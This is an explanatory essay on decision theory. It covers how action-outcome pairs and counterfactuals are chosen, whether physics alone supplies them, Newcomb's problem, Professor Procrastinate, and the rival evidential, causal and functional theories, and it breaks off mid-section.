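# What a decision theory adds to physics and ethics: choosing which counterfactuals an agent compares

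## What are action-outcome pairs, and why ask where they come from?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cares about the outcome. An agent is anything that chooses, most often a person. In outline, the agent lists the actions open to it, works out what would happen if it took each one, and takes the action with the best outcome. An action together with what would happen if the agent took it is called an action-outcome pair. If a pair is wrong, the agent may choose badly even if it ranks the outcomes sensibly.

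Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about how to fill in the list of action-outcome pairs. Two people can agree on the physical facts and on what is worth having, and still write down different pairs.

### A choice as a table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student wondering whether to study for an exam. The student's situation fits in a small table. The numbers are illustrative, with passing worth 10 points to the student and the effort of studying subtracting 2.

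| | The student passes | The student fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Pass, effort spent: 8 | Fail, effort wasted: −2 |
| Don't study | Pass, free evening: 10 | Fail, free evening: 0 |

Each row is an option, an action that counts as available in this decision. Each column is a state of the world, and a row and a column together determine an outcome. The number in each cell is that outcome's utility, or how much the student values it.

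The student now reasons, "If I am going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if I am going to fail, it is also wasted effort, so I shouldn't study." Not studying does score 2 points higher in each column, but the argument wrongly treats the columns as independent of the rows, when studying makes passing more likely.

To repair the reasoning the student needs credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Suppose the student's credence in passing is 90% if they study and 40% if they don't. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes' utilities, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes the option:

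EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

where A is the option and the sum runs over the states S. Studying comes to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7. Not studying comes to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The student should study. The pair for studying, then, does not join the action to one definite outcome. It joins it to a spread of outcomes, 90% on passing tired and 10% on failing tired, and only where the agent is certain of the result does the spread shrink to a single entry.

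The "if" in the formula is awkward because the student will take only one of the two actions, so the other row describes something that never happens. A counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if something were so, whether or not it is so, and every row of a decision table relies on one. The "if" of elementary logic doesn't help because it makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* gives the example of a piece of butter that nobody heated. By this rule, it is true that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F, and also true that it would not have. A student who used this "if" could prove that skipping the work leads to a pass and also that it leads to a fail.

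Probability theory has a better candidate, the conditional probability of passing given studying, which works well enough for the exam. But it measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without affecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the second, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Someone who wanted heads on the second toss would gain nothing by arranging for heads on the first.

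### Why the pairs do not come for free

A video game player is given the action-outcome pairs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts an imaginary agent, Alexei, who plays such a game, with another, Emmy, who "is playing real life". Because Alexei is outside the game, Alexei can treat it as a function from button presses to rewards and pick the press with the largest reward. Emmy is part of the world she wants to improve. Her action is one more fact about that world, and she takes only one, so she isn't given a function that assigns an outcome to each action she might take. The LessWrong post *Decisions are not about changing the world* draws a drastic conclusion from a similar picture, which is that if people are automata that obey physical law, then what feels like making a choice is really finding out which possible world one lives in.

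The action half of the pair is also hard to define. Schwarz (2020) asks what an agent's options are and sets out two requirements that conflict. An option should contain no information the agent is unsure of, but the options should be detailed enough to distinguish all the available acts. "Pass the exam" fails the first requirement because the student may not manage it. "Study for three hours" fails too if a fire alarm might go off. The student can weaken the option to "try to study", but an option weakened too far may no longer distinguish one act from another. Schwarz finds every existing proposal inadequate and suggests a special class of "virtual" propositions to stand in for options during deliberation.

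### The 2011 exchange

The question of who supplies the pairs came up almost by accident in *Rationality Quotes* (2011), the June instalment of a monthly quotation thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. After a reader posted a line from the philosopher Robert Nozick, another reader, Will_Sawin, asked why anyone should read a writer who was not a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges actions purely by their results. The argument that followed turned to whether timeless decision theory (TDT), then popular on the forum, was really a form of deontology, which judges actions by rules or duties.

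A commenter replied that TDT was not an ethical theory. By the commenter's definition, a decision theory supplies the agent's options as "pairs of actions and results", and an ethical theory determines which are better.

In the case the commenter was discussing, kidnappers are holding your friend for ransom. You value your friend's life above the money, so it seems you should pay. One participant said that a follower of TDT would refuse, because being someone who would pay caused the kidnapping. (Participants later agreed that this reasoning fitted a related theory better than TDT itself.) Both lines of reasoning value the friend's life above the money, although the refusal sounded to one reader like obedience to a rule. They differ over which outcome to pair with "pay", since the first pairs it with the friend coming home and the second with the kidnapping happening in the first place.

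Another commenter, wedrifid, thought this gave decision theory too much credit. On wedrifid's view, one only has to add to physics "any possible mechanism of varying any element in your model of the universe". Given a complete model of the world, one can change the part that represents the agent's action and work out what follows. Doing this for every action gives a function that yields every action-result pair, without a theory of rational choice. wedrifid thought this made it even easier to separate the investigation of facts from ethics.

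The reply was that a way of varying the model is already a decision theory. Someone who varies it by "causal surgery" is using causal decision theory. The LessWrong post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that the agent calculates as if the act had been cut off from its physical causes, so changing the act leaves those causes as they were. Someone who instead changes every element that carries out the same computation is using timeless decision theory (TDT). *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes this as surgery on "the logical output of that computation". If there are two copies of an agent, surgery on one copy's act leaves the other copy's act alone, while surgery on the shared computation changes both, so the same model and action yield different results under the two theories.

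wedrifid did not accept this. Decision theories such as these do need action-result pairs, but producing pairs is not enough to make something a decision theory. A full mathematical map from every possible state to its results would be "just a solid understanding of all of physics". A decision theory is a system for choosing which counterfactuals to consider and compare. The other commenter then asked what would be left without such a system. The answer would be every world-history, possible and impossible alike, and how is anyone to decide anything from that? "That is what the decision theory is for!" wedrifid answered.

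The other side also objected that the unselected list gives the options you would have "were you God". A bystander remarked that the two sides disagreed only about definitions.

The bystander was mostly right. By the end, both sides agreed that nobody can choose from the unselected list and that a decision theory has to narrow it. They disagreed about whether to call the full list a list of action-outcome pairs. The reply to wedrifid seems stronger there. A function gives one result for each action. If any mechanism of variation is allowed, the same action is paired with many different results, and the physicist has no way to tell which of these candidate pairs hold. Still, wedrifid was right that one can list the candidates without any view about how to choose.

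Participants used the word "counterfactual" in two senses, and the confusion made the thread harder to follow. Some meant what the world would be like if they did something they are not going to do. Others meant what it would be like if something outside their control had gone differently, such as a coin landing heads instead of tails. Action-outcome pairs are counterfactuals about the agent's own action, though in some theories the agent also considers how it would have acted if the coin had landed the other way.

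### Predicting, selecting, ranking

Three jobs were tangled together in the exchange. One is to say what follows from what: given this state of the world and these laws, what happens next? That is prediction, and it belongs to physics and the other sciences. Another is to say which alternatives to compare. When the student asks what would happen without studying, should they imagine a world just like this one except for an idle evening, or a world in which they were a lazier person all term? A selection rule answers questions of this kind. It is the part of a decision theory that says, for each option, which possible histories count as what would happen if the agent took it. The remaining job is to say which result is better, and both sides of the exchange left that to ethics. (A side dispute about Kant's test, which asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way, suggests that the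 border may not be so clean.)

In the exam example, it is easy to overlook that a decision theory selects which counterfactuals the student compares. The student gets much the same answer by asking what studying would cause as by asking what it would be evidence for, because studying is evidence of a good result by helping to cause one. The selection is easier to see when the two answers differ. Nozick, whose quotation started the thread, published the standard example in 1969.

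### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is named after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent faces two boxes, one clear and one opaque, and may take the opaque box alone or take both. The clear box holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

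| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so whatever the opaque box holds, the two together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

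The argument for taking both boxes has the same form as the student's bad argument for not studying. In each, one row of the table has the better outcome in every column. The student's argument fails because studying affects whether the student passes. People who take both boxes say their choice has no such effect, because it cannot change a forecast that has already been made. People who take one box reply that the chance of finding the million is much higher given that they take one box than given that they take both, just as the chance of passing was higher given that the student studied.

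The essential feature of this problem is that a worse act is correlated with a good state that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is common enough, even if a reliable predictor of this sort may seem fanciful. For example, a medical condition may cause both an illness and a taste for some pleasant habit. The habit is then a sign of the illness but does no harm, so giving it up would be good news about one's health without improving it.

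So long as the predictor can make a mistake, all four cells of the table describe possible histories. The table is a small version of wedrifid's uncut list, with two results beside each action. Everyone in the dispute accepts the set-up and prefers more money to less. They disagree about how to reduce the four cells to one entry per action, and the main decision theories use different rules for this.

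An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs outcomes by their probability given the action, and takes one box. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) weighs them by what the action would bring about, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause, and takes both. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment contrasts an option's evidential connections to possible outcomes with the agent's beliefs about its causal connections to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent takes one box because it weighs outcomes by what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

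These instructions are not equally complete. EDT can take its "if" from probability theory, which defines the probability of S given A as P(S and A) / P(A), as long as the agent gives the action some chance of happening. CDT has less existing theory to draw on. *Why would you do that?* generally supports CDT and treats taking both boxes as certainly right, but raises a worry about how exactly the theory should spell out how good the world would be if you were to choose A. FDT's instructions are even less complete, because the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. As *On Functional Decision Theory* points out, Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out probabilities under that supposition, and they flag this as the theory's main open question.

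## Does a complete physical model already list what an agent could do?

In the 2011 exchange, wedrifid held that physics, plus some way of varying the model, is enough to produce every action-outcome pair. On this physics-only view, a decision theory may choose among the pairs but adds none. A complete physical model consists of the laws of nature and a full description of the world's state at one time. Together these determine every later state, or its probability if the laws involve chance.

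According to *Laws of Nature and Their Modal Surface Structure*, a law gives a system a space of possible states and constrains how the system develops over time. For example, a planet's possible states are all the combinations of position and velocity it might have, most of which it will never have. *How do Laws Produce the Future?* (2024) describes the form a law might need in order to produce the future. Such a law takes the properties of the present and the very recent past as input and outputs how those properties change in the next instant. If we write the law as a function called step, a world that starts in state s goes on to step(s), then to step(step(s)), and so on.

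The function accepts any possible state as its input, including states the world is never in. If the input state has an apple in mid-air, applying the function makes the apple fall. It seems that an agent could get the pairs in the same way. For each action, the agent would edit the present state so that it takes that action, then run the law forward to see what happens. The actual starting state is less useful by itself, because under deterministic laws it leads to only one history, in which the agent takes only one action.

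The difficulty is in the editing, and it shows up even in a world small enough to write out in full.

### A world with three bits

This world is a version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that never errs. It has three variables. The agent's make-up, d, is 1 or 2. The opaque box is full (m = 1) or empty (m = 0). The action, a, is 1 if the agent takes only the opaque box and 2 if it takes both. The clear box always holds $1,000.

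The law sets m = 1 if d = 1 and m = 0 if d = 2, as if the predictor had read the agent's make-up and filled the box to match. It also sets a = d. The starting state is the value of d, which is 1 in the actual world. If we ignore the law, d, m and a can take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of values.

| Make-up d | Box m | Action a | Payoff | Obeys the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | Yes (actual) |
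| 1 | 1 | 2 | $1,001,000 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | $1,000 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | $1,001,000 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | $0 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | $1,000 | Yes |

The actual history gives a single pair, one box with $1,000,000. That pair is true, but the agent has nothing to compare it with.

If the starting state in Newcomb's problem can vary but the physical law can't, there are two possible histories, one in which the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 and one in which the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

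If everything may vary, the eight histories give four distinct pairs of action and payoff. Each pair appears twice because the agent's make-up doesn't affect the payoff once the box's contents and the action are fixed. Taking one box now yields either $1,000,000 or $0, and taking both yields either $1,001,000 or $1,000.

An agent can't look for the action with the highest payoff on this last list, because each action has two payoffs. There are four ways to keep one payoff for each action. If the agent keeps $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, it should take one box. In the other three cases, it should take both.

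Keeping a spread of payoffs doesn't avoid the problem. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, and q the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. Then

EU(one box) = 1,000,000 × p

EU(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × q + 1,000

so one box is better exactly when p − q is greater than 0.001. The list of eight histories contains neither p nor q.

If an agent treats every combination on the full list equally, it ignores how likely each one is. Taking both boxes then beats taking one on the worst payoff ($1,000 against $0), the best payoff ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) and the plain average ($501,000 against $500,000). But by the same comparisons, the student with the exam should never study, since not studying has the better worst case, best case and plain average (5 points against 3). These comparisons leave out the reason to study, which is that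 studying makes passing likelier.

The two lawful histories keep the connection between the action and the rest of the world, so perhaps the physicist should supply only those two pairs. But in the second history the agent has had a different make-up from the start. People who take both boxes will say that it describes what happens to another sort of agent, and that they wanted to know what *this* agent would get by also taking the second box.

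Besides, each action matches exactly one lawful history only because the example is so small. Suppose there is a fourth bit, t, which is 1 if a thief empties the opaque box overnight and 0 if not, and suppose the law doesn't connect t with anything else. Now there are four lawful histories, and an agent who takes one box gets $1,000,000 in one of them and $0 in another. The real universe has an enormous number of facts like t. To restore the match, the agent could reasonably hold t at its actual value because the thief's visit doesn't depend on what the agent does, but people who take both boxes say the same about m. An agent who holds t fixed and lets m vary needs a reason for treating them differently, and the law and the starting state don't provide one by themselves.

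*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes a dilemma that applies to every event in a deterministic model. For the event to have been different, either something violated the laws or the background conditions were different.

### Pearl's closed universe

Experimenters can change one thing and leave the rest alone without breaking the laws of nature because they are outside their experiments. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a 1996 lecture that became the epilogue to his book *Causality*, the computer scientist Pearl (2009) considers the case where nothing is outside the experiment.

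Pearl was answering the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1913 that advanced sciences make no use of causes. With Newton's law f = ma, you can calculate any of the three quantities from the other two. People say that force causes acceleration and never that acceleration causes force, but the equation contains no such direction. Pearl replies that "A causes B" and "B causes A" describe two different models, which differ in what happens when someone manipulates A or B. He then imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world model, made up of all the equations of physics.

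Pearl concedes that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". An intervention sets a variable from outside the model and cuts its links to its usual causes, but nothing is outside a model of everything. In practice, Pearl adds, scientists study one piece of the universe and treat the rest as background. The asymmetry between cause and effect comes from that choice of what to include.

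Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye. As a whole, the system is a mass of particles and photons obeying a symmetric equation. The physics is the same whichever part of the system one considers, but the causal direction changes. In the part with the object, the movement of the hand causes a light ray to change its angle, while in the part with the brain, the light ray causes the hand to move.

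The same thing happens in the three-bit world. If only the last movement of the agent's hand counts as outside, a may vary while the law still sets m from d. Since d = 1, the box is full whatever a is, and an agent that takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. If the agent's whole make-up counts as outside, d varies, the box and the action vary with it, and an agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000. Nothing in the three bits or the law identifies either boundary as the agent's own. *Embedded Agency* describes the same uncertainty for a robot that shares its source code and experiences with a second robot. The robot may think it controls one action or two, depending on where it draws the line around itself.

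*Causality and chance in relativistic quantum field theories* (2014) argues from physics for a similar conclusion, that even a fundamental theory "cannot by itself specify the consequences" of the interventions one would need to consider. An intervention uses a variable outside the theory's model. One can try to extend the model to include that variable, but the extended model may contradict the original, in which case the intervention is conceivable but physically impossible.

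A defender of the physics-only view can answer that this only shows that intervention is a bad concept, since it no longer applies when one considers the whole of reality. *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (2021) anticipates this answer and replies that physicists rely on the concept too. For example, Einstein's principle of locality says that an external influence on one system has no direct influence on another, distant one. Anyone who gives up the concept of an external influence has to find another way to state that principle.

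A more constructive answer is to deny that physics should begin with the whole universe. *The Open Systems View* (2021) challenges treating closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings, as fundamental. The universe may be the only closed system, and the methods of most sciences outside physics don't require them to derive an open system's behaviour from that of a larger closed one. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) accepts that causal concepts have no use in the fundamental physics of closed systems, and bases its account of causation on the physics of open ones.

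This somewhat weakens Pearl's argument. If physics is about open systems to begin with, it already distinguishes an inside from an outside, and that distinction needn't involve people. *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) points out that a meteorite can intervene on the surface of the moon. An intervention requires only a system whose behaviour one follows and something else acting on it whose behaviour one disregards. But there are countless open systems in and around any agent, including its hand, its brain, and the agent together with the predictor's file on it. Somebody still has to choose one of these systems to get the pairs.

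Pearl's argument applies only to interventions, which evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't use. An agent following EDT needs only the probability of each outcome given each action, and a model of the whole universe can supply that as long as the agent is unsure which universe it is in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* describes such a case in its framework for learning agents. The agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions and observations. The framework still has to specify how the agent predicts the results of its next action. The agent could treat the action as evidence about which universe it is in, or it could intervene on the action, which amounts to updating its beliefs on its observations but not on its actions. The framework uses the evidential method, but the agent's beliefs about the universes are the same in both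 cases, so those beliefs don't determine which method to use.

### What makes something an option?

So far, the example has specified the actions. The three-bit world has a variable called a, where 1 means taking one box. A physical description of a person has no such variable. It covers an enormous number of particles, and somebody has to specify which parts of their behavior count as the person's actions and what the alternatives to those actions are.

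At each turn, a chess program lists the legal moves, estimates how good the position would be after each, and plays the move with the best estimate. The moves on the list are options only because the programmer labelled them as options. These labels may be bad. If a careless programmer listed "move the pawn off the board" with a high score, the program would choose it and nothing would happen. Even good labels are strange, because the program is deterministic. Given the position and the contents of its memory, the laws of physics rule out every move on the list except the one it will play.

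If a label is enough to make something an option, then a pebble has options, such as rolling uphill, hovering or staying where it is. If we give a score of 1 to whatever the laws of physics make the pebble do and 0 to everything else, the pebble counts as picking the best option every time. Nobody thinks the pebble is making decisions, but it "could" do these things in the same sense that the chess program could make the moves it won't make.

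Looking inside the program and the pebble reveals a physical difference between them. The program's list and its scores exist in memory, and an engineer could in principle read them out and trace how they lead to the move. The pebble contains nothing of the sort. This difference counts in favour of the physics-only view, but inspection finds only what a chooser treats as its options, which would include the pawn's departure from the board.

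In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) looks for a better sense of "can". Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they think about it, but a hiker at a junction will turn left or right depending on what they believe and want, and on how these combine into a decision. Schwarz therefore calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and holds that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. The pebble has no options because it has no beliefs or desires to vary. This account is compatible with determinism, because the hiker can have options even if their beliefs and desires have causes of their own.

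This is a good answer to the pebble, but it makes what the hiker can do depend on another counterfactual, about what would happen if the hiker wanted something else. Schwarz notes that we should probably exclude readings on which the past would also have been different. So we already have to select some counterfactuals over others to list the options, before asking about the outcome of any of them.

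The available acts also have to be described, and the description should contain nothing the agent is unsure of. To show why, Schwarz imagines a walker who finds a bush that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan. Suppose the walker's credence in tutsan is 80%, a blueberry is worth 1, poisoning is worth −100 and walking on is worth 0 (the numbers are illustrative). If the option is "eat a berry from this bush", its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−100) = −79.8, so the walker should leave it alone. If the option is "eat a blueberry", its expected utility is 1, because nobody who eats a blueberry has eaten a tutsan berry, so the walker should eat.

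Suppose the bush is in fact a blueberry bush. Then "eat a blueberry" is a true description of what the walker would be doing, and a complete physical model would include it, but it is still the wrong description for the walker to use in deciding. The physical facts determine what each act is, but the walker has to choose using a description that omits some of those facts, and what the walker knows determines which ones to omit.

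Mullen (2018) proposes that a person's options are typically the decisions they are certain they can make. This handles the berry example well, because the walker can decide to eat from the bush without knowing what grows on it. Schwarz doubts that anyone is certain enough. Even "raise my arms" fails, because there is a tiny chance that the chooser is a brain in a vat and has no arms. If the chooser dreads being a brain in a vat, raising their arms will look attractive merely because such a brain couldn't do it.

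Schwarz's other demand, that a description should distinguish the act from every other available act, causes the opposite problem. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives the example of an expert marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adjusts for the wind and the rifle's quirks, in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different joint settings. "Shoot at the target" covers all of them, so it doesn't specify which one the marksman chooses. A list of exact joint angles would distinguish them, but the marksman doesn't know the angles and couldn't use them to choose. A physical model contains the angles to any precision, but that doesn't help find a description the marksman could use.

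A version of the same problem arises in research on causation. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that causal relations between quantities are often well defined only once someone specifies which actions count as elementary, meaning actions that change one quantity directly. The paper leaves the question of why some actions should be more elementary than others outside its framework.

### Professor Procrastinate

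In a standard case, philosophers agree about what the agent will do but disagree about which outcome to pair with an option. Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes it. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. The professor is able to agree and then write the review, but if the professor agrees, they will put it off and never write it.

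| What the professor does | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the review | A first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so the student asks someone else | A second-rate job offer |
| Agrees and doesn't write it | No job offer |

Actualists think the professor should decline, because what would actually follow from agreeing is no review and no job. Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action the professor could take. In this report's terms, actualists pair "agree" with the bottom row of the table, while possibilists let the professor pair it with the top row.

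Both sides have the facts right and agree that the professor could write the review but wouldn't. Even if a complete physical model could predict the professor's conduct, it would give both sides the same prediction and wouldn't settle their disagreement.

The model makes the physics-only view look even worse. Suppose the professor is going to decline. The model predicts that, and it also predicts that if the starting state were one in which they agreed, they would never get round to writing. When the professor deliberates, today's answer counts as open and next week's idleness counts as fixed. But nothing in the physics distinguishes them, since both are movements of the same body under the same laws.

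Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in 1986, distinguished how to evaluate options from which options to consider. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their view that the right set of options depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to". If the question is whether the professor ought to agree, the comparison is between agreeing and what they would do instead. If the question is what they ought to do over the whole period, the comparison is among all the fully specified courses of action, including agreeing and then writing.

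*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter as accepting an odd consequence of this. The professor ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write, though nobody can do both. Jackson and Pargetter reply that the professor could still do everything the professor ought to do. The only reason for saying no is that the professor wouldn't write the review after saying yes, and that reason would no longer hold if the professor did say yes and write it.

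*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* sides with actualism on how to evaluate options, but finds little of substance in the argument over which set of options to consider. Everyone agrees which of any two options is better, so on this view the remaining disagreement is about how to understand the English word "ought". That may be right about the word, but it doesn't tell the professor what to answer today. The answer depends on whether the professor can choose "agree and write" now or could only go on to choose it later.

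Schwarz's account of "can" helps settle which options the professor has. If no decision available today would bring about the writing next week, then "agree and write" is not one of today's options, which is the actualist's answer. But the account doesn't settle what the professor would be like if they took one of their options. *Why would you do that?* uses the professor's case to raise this further problem. Suppose the professor is going to decline for good reasons. In the imagined case where they agree, do they have the same beliefs and desires as they actually do?

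If the professor's motives may change to fit the choice, then a professor who agrees is presumably one who expects to finish, perhaps out of a stronger sense of duty. That professor would write the review, so agreeing wrongly looks like a good idea. If the professor's motives must stay the same, agreeing is a kind of glitch, because it goes against all their own reasons. The post gives the example of someone who is afraid of heights and is deciding whether to walk to a cliff edge. With their motives held fixed, they find themselves walking towards the edge for no reason, turn round in alarm and seek medical advice. People deciding whether to go and look at the view don't mean to consider that scenario.

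In the comments, a reader suggests holding some assumptions fixed, such as that people carry on with what they have started, and adds that a lot depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. If the review is due in thirty minutes, sitting down and writing it may seem like a single option. It may equally seem that the professor can only choose to *start*, and will face another decision in ten minutes, when they get bored. A physical model would record every keystroke in those thirty minutes without dividing the time into decisions.

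### What physics does supply

The physics-only view gets a good deal right. Physicists can answer most questions about what would happen if something were different by changing the initial conditions and solving the equations. *If Metrical Structure Were Not Dynamical* (2015) calls this the natural and effective way to handle such questions in every physical theory except general relativity. A theory of rational choice adds nothing to the calculation. *Laws of Physics* (2023) makes the related point that deliberation depends on working out what would follow from different suppositions, and that this requires laws, since logic alone won't connect a supposition to its result.

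General relativity is the exception because the method depends on a fixed background against which one can speak of the same system at the same place and time under different conditions. In general relativity, the geometry of space and time depends on what is in it, so changing the matter also changes the background, and there is no ready-made way to say what has stayed the same. This difficulty doesn't affect an everyday decision such as whether to study, but it does count against the idea that the most complete physics would itself specify how to vary things.

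The physicist Rovelli makes perhaps the best case for the view in *Agency in Physics* (2020). Textbooks often describe what happens "if we compress a gas", but Rovelli points out that this sentence loses nothing if we remove the agent. The gas warms when something compresses it, whether that is a person with a piston or the wind pushing air down a mountainside. Laws have the form "whenever this, then that", and physical theories describe whole spaces of possibilities to which the "whenever" applies. On this account, physics already contains conditionals, and wedrifid was right that we don't need a theory of choice to get them.

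Rovelli also explains how a deterministic world can contain alternatives. Suppose an agent chooses between N courses of action. On a large scale, the N possible histories are the same until the choice and differ afterwards. This is consistent with determinism because a large-scale description leaves out microscopic details. Many microscopic histories fit the same large-scale past, and they lead to different actions. A physicist could therefore propose that an agent's options are the branches compatible with the large-scale past, and that the outcome of each option is whatever happens along its branch.

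This proposal uses only physics to explain where the pairs come from, but it depends on which facts count as large-scale. In the three-bit world, if the agent's make-up is one of them, the past allows only one action, so the agent has no options. The proposal is also too broad. In Rovelli's own model of choosing, a warm body is in occasional contact with a colder one that has N parts. When heat passes to one of the parts, this "selects" one of N alternatives and produces log₂ N bits of information. That may well be the right physics of choosing, but a warm pebble among cold ones would also fit the model. And on Rovelli's account, describing something as an agent means ignoring some of the physical links that lead to its behaviour, but the laws don't determine which links to ignore.

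In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes (2024) proposes a way to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. One rewinds the universe to a time when that action had a reasonable probability of coming about, then asks how probable each result is given the action. The dynamics of the system determine how far back to go, so the answer doesn't depend on the context of the conversation. If this works, physical facts settle a good deal that other accounts leave to judgement. But the proposal is still a selection rule, because one could adopt a different rule, such as always rewinding to the moment of action, without changing the laws or the state of the world.

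The facts do limit which rules are any good. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses a 1,000-ohm resistor with one volt across it and a current of one milliamp through it. If the supply maintains a constant voltage, an engineer will say that the voltage causes the current. If the supply maintains a constant current, the engineer will say that the current causes the voltage. The readings are the same in both circuits, but swapping in a different resistor changes the current in the first and the voltage in the second. An engineer who uses the wrong model will predict the wrong change, and can discover the error by swapping the resistor.

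The post concludes that the person making a model mainly decides which what-if questions it should answer, although the circuit makes some sets of questions far easier to answer together than others. For circuits, it hardly matters who decides, since an engineer who wants to know about a new resistor can fit one. The agent in front of the two boxes can't run that kind of test. It can watch other people choose and see that those who take one box leave with more money. People who take both boxes don't deny this, but they will say it shows only what happens to other people with other boxes.

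## How do rival decision theories get different pairs from the same facts?

People who take one box and people who take both can begin with the same formula. Kment writes it as

U(A) = Σ Cr_A(O) × V(O)

where A is an option and the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. V(O) is the value the agent places on an outcome. Cr_A(O) is the agent's credence in that outcome on the supposition that it does A. These credences, written down for every option, are the agent's action-outcome pairs.

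The main theories agree about V. They disagree about Cr_A because they have different ideas of what it means to suppose that one does something, so each theory's contribution is its selection rule. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, quote the philosopher James Joyce, who sees decision theories as disagreeing "about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Joyce also proved a theorem, which covers all three theories, that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will want to maximize a sum of this kind. The axioms leave open how the agent should form Cr_A.

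Pearl (2021) remarks in *Causation and Decision Theory* that decision theorists have studied utility closely but written relatively little about the probability of an outcome under an action.

### Evidence or causes

For an agent following EDT, Cr_A(O) is the ordinary conditional probability of O given A. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. Then

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

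EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and the agent takes one box. An agent following CDT uses the same credence that the opaque box is full for both options, because neither option affects what is in it. If that credence is c, then

EU(one box) = c × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = c × 1,001,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000 = c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever c is, so the agent doesn't need to know c to decide.

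These rules supply the two probabilities that the three-bit world did not determine. Under EDT, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the agent takes one box and 1% likely if it takes both, while under CDT the probability is the same either way.

The same beliefs can lead to either answer. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is 99% reliable, its credences in the four possible histories are as follows:

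| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes one box | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| The agent takes both | 0.5% | 49.5% |

A follower of EDT supposes that it takes one box by deleting the bottom row and scaling the top row up until it adds to 100%. The opaque box is then 99% likely to be full. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes another method, called imaging, which Joyce and Howard Sobel use to state CDT. The agent moves the probability of each history in which it takes both boxes to the corresponding history in which it takes one. If the corresponding history is the one with the same amount in the opaque box, the 0.5% moves up the left column and the 49.5% moves up the right. The box is then 50% likely to be full, and the same method gives 50% if the agent takes both. Taking one box is therefore worth $500,000, and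 taking both is worth $501,000.

Imaging needs a rule for matching histories, which the table of credences doesn't include. If the agent instead matched histories by whether the predictor was right, the 49.5% in the bottom right would move to the top left, and imaging would give the same answer as EDT.

### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* uses a standard pair of sentences to explain the difference between evidence and counterfactuals. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since we know someone shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is true only if there was a second gunman in reserve. We judge the first sentence by adding a piece of news to what we already know, and the second by imagining that Oswald had acted differently and working out what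 would have followed.

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a version of CDT that uses sentences of the "would have" kind. They were developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis in 1972. Their rule is

Cr_A(O) = Cr(if the agent were to do A, O would result)

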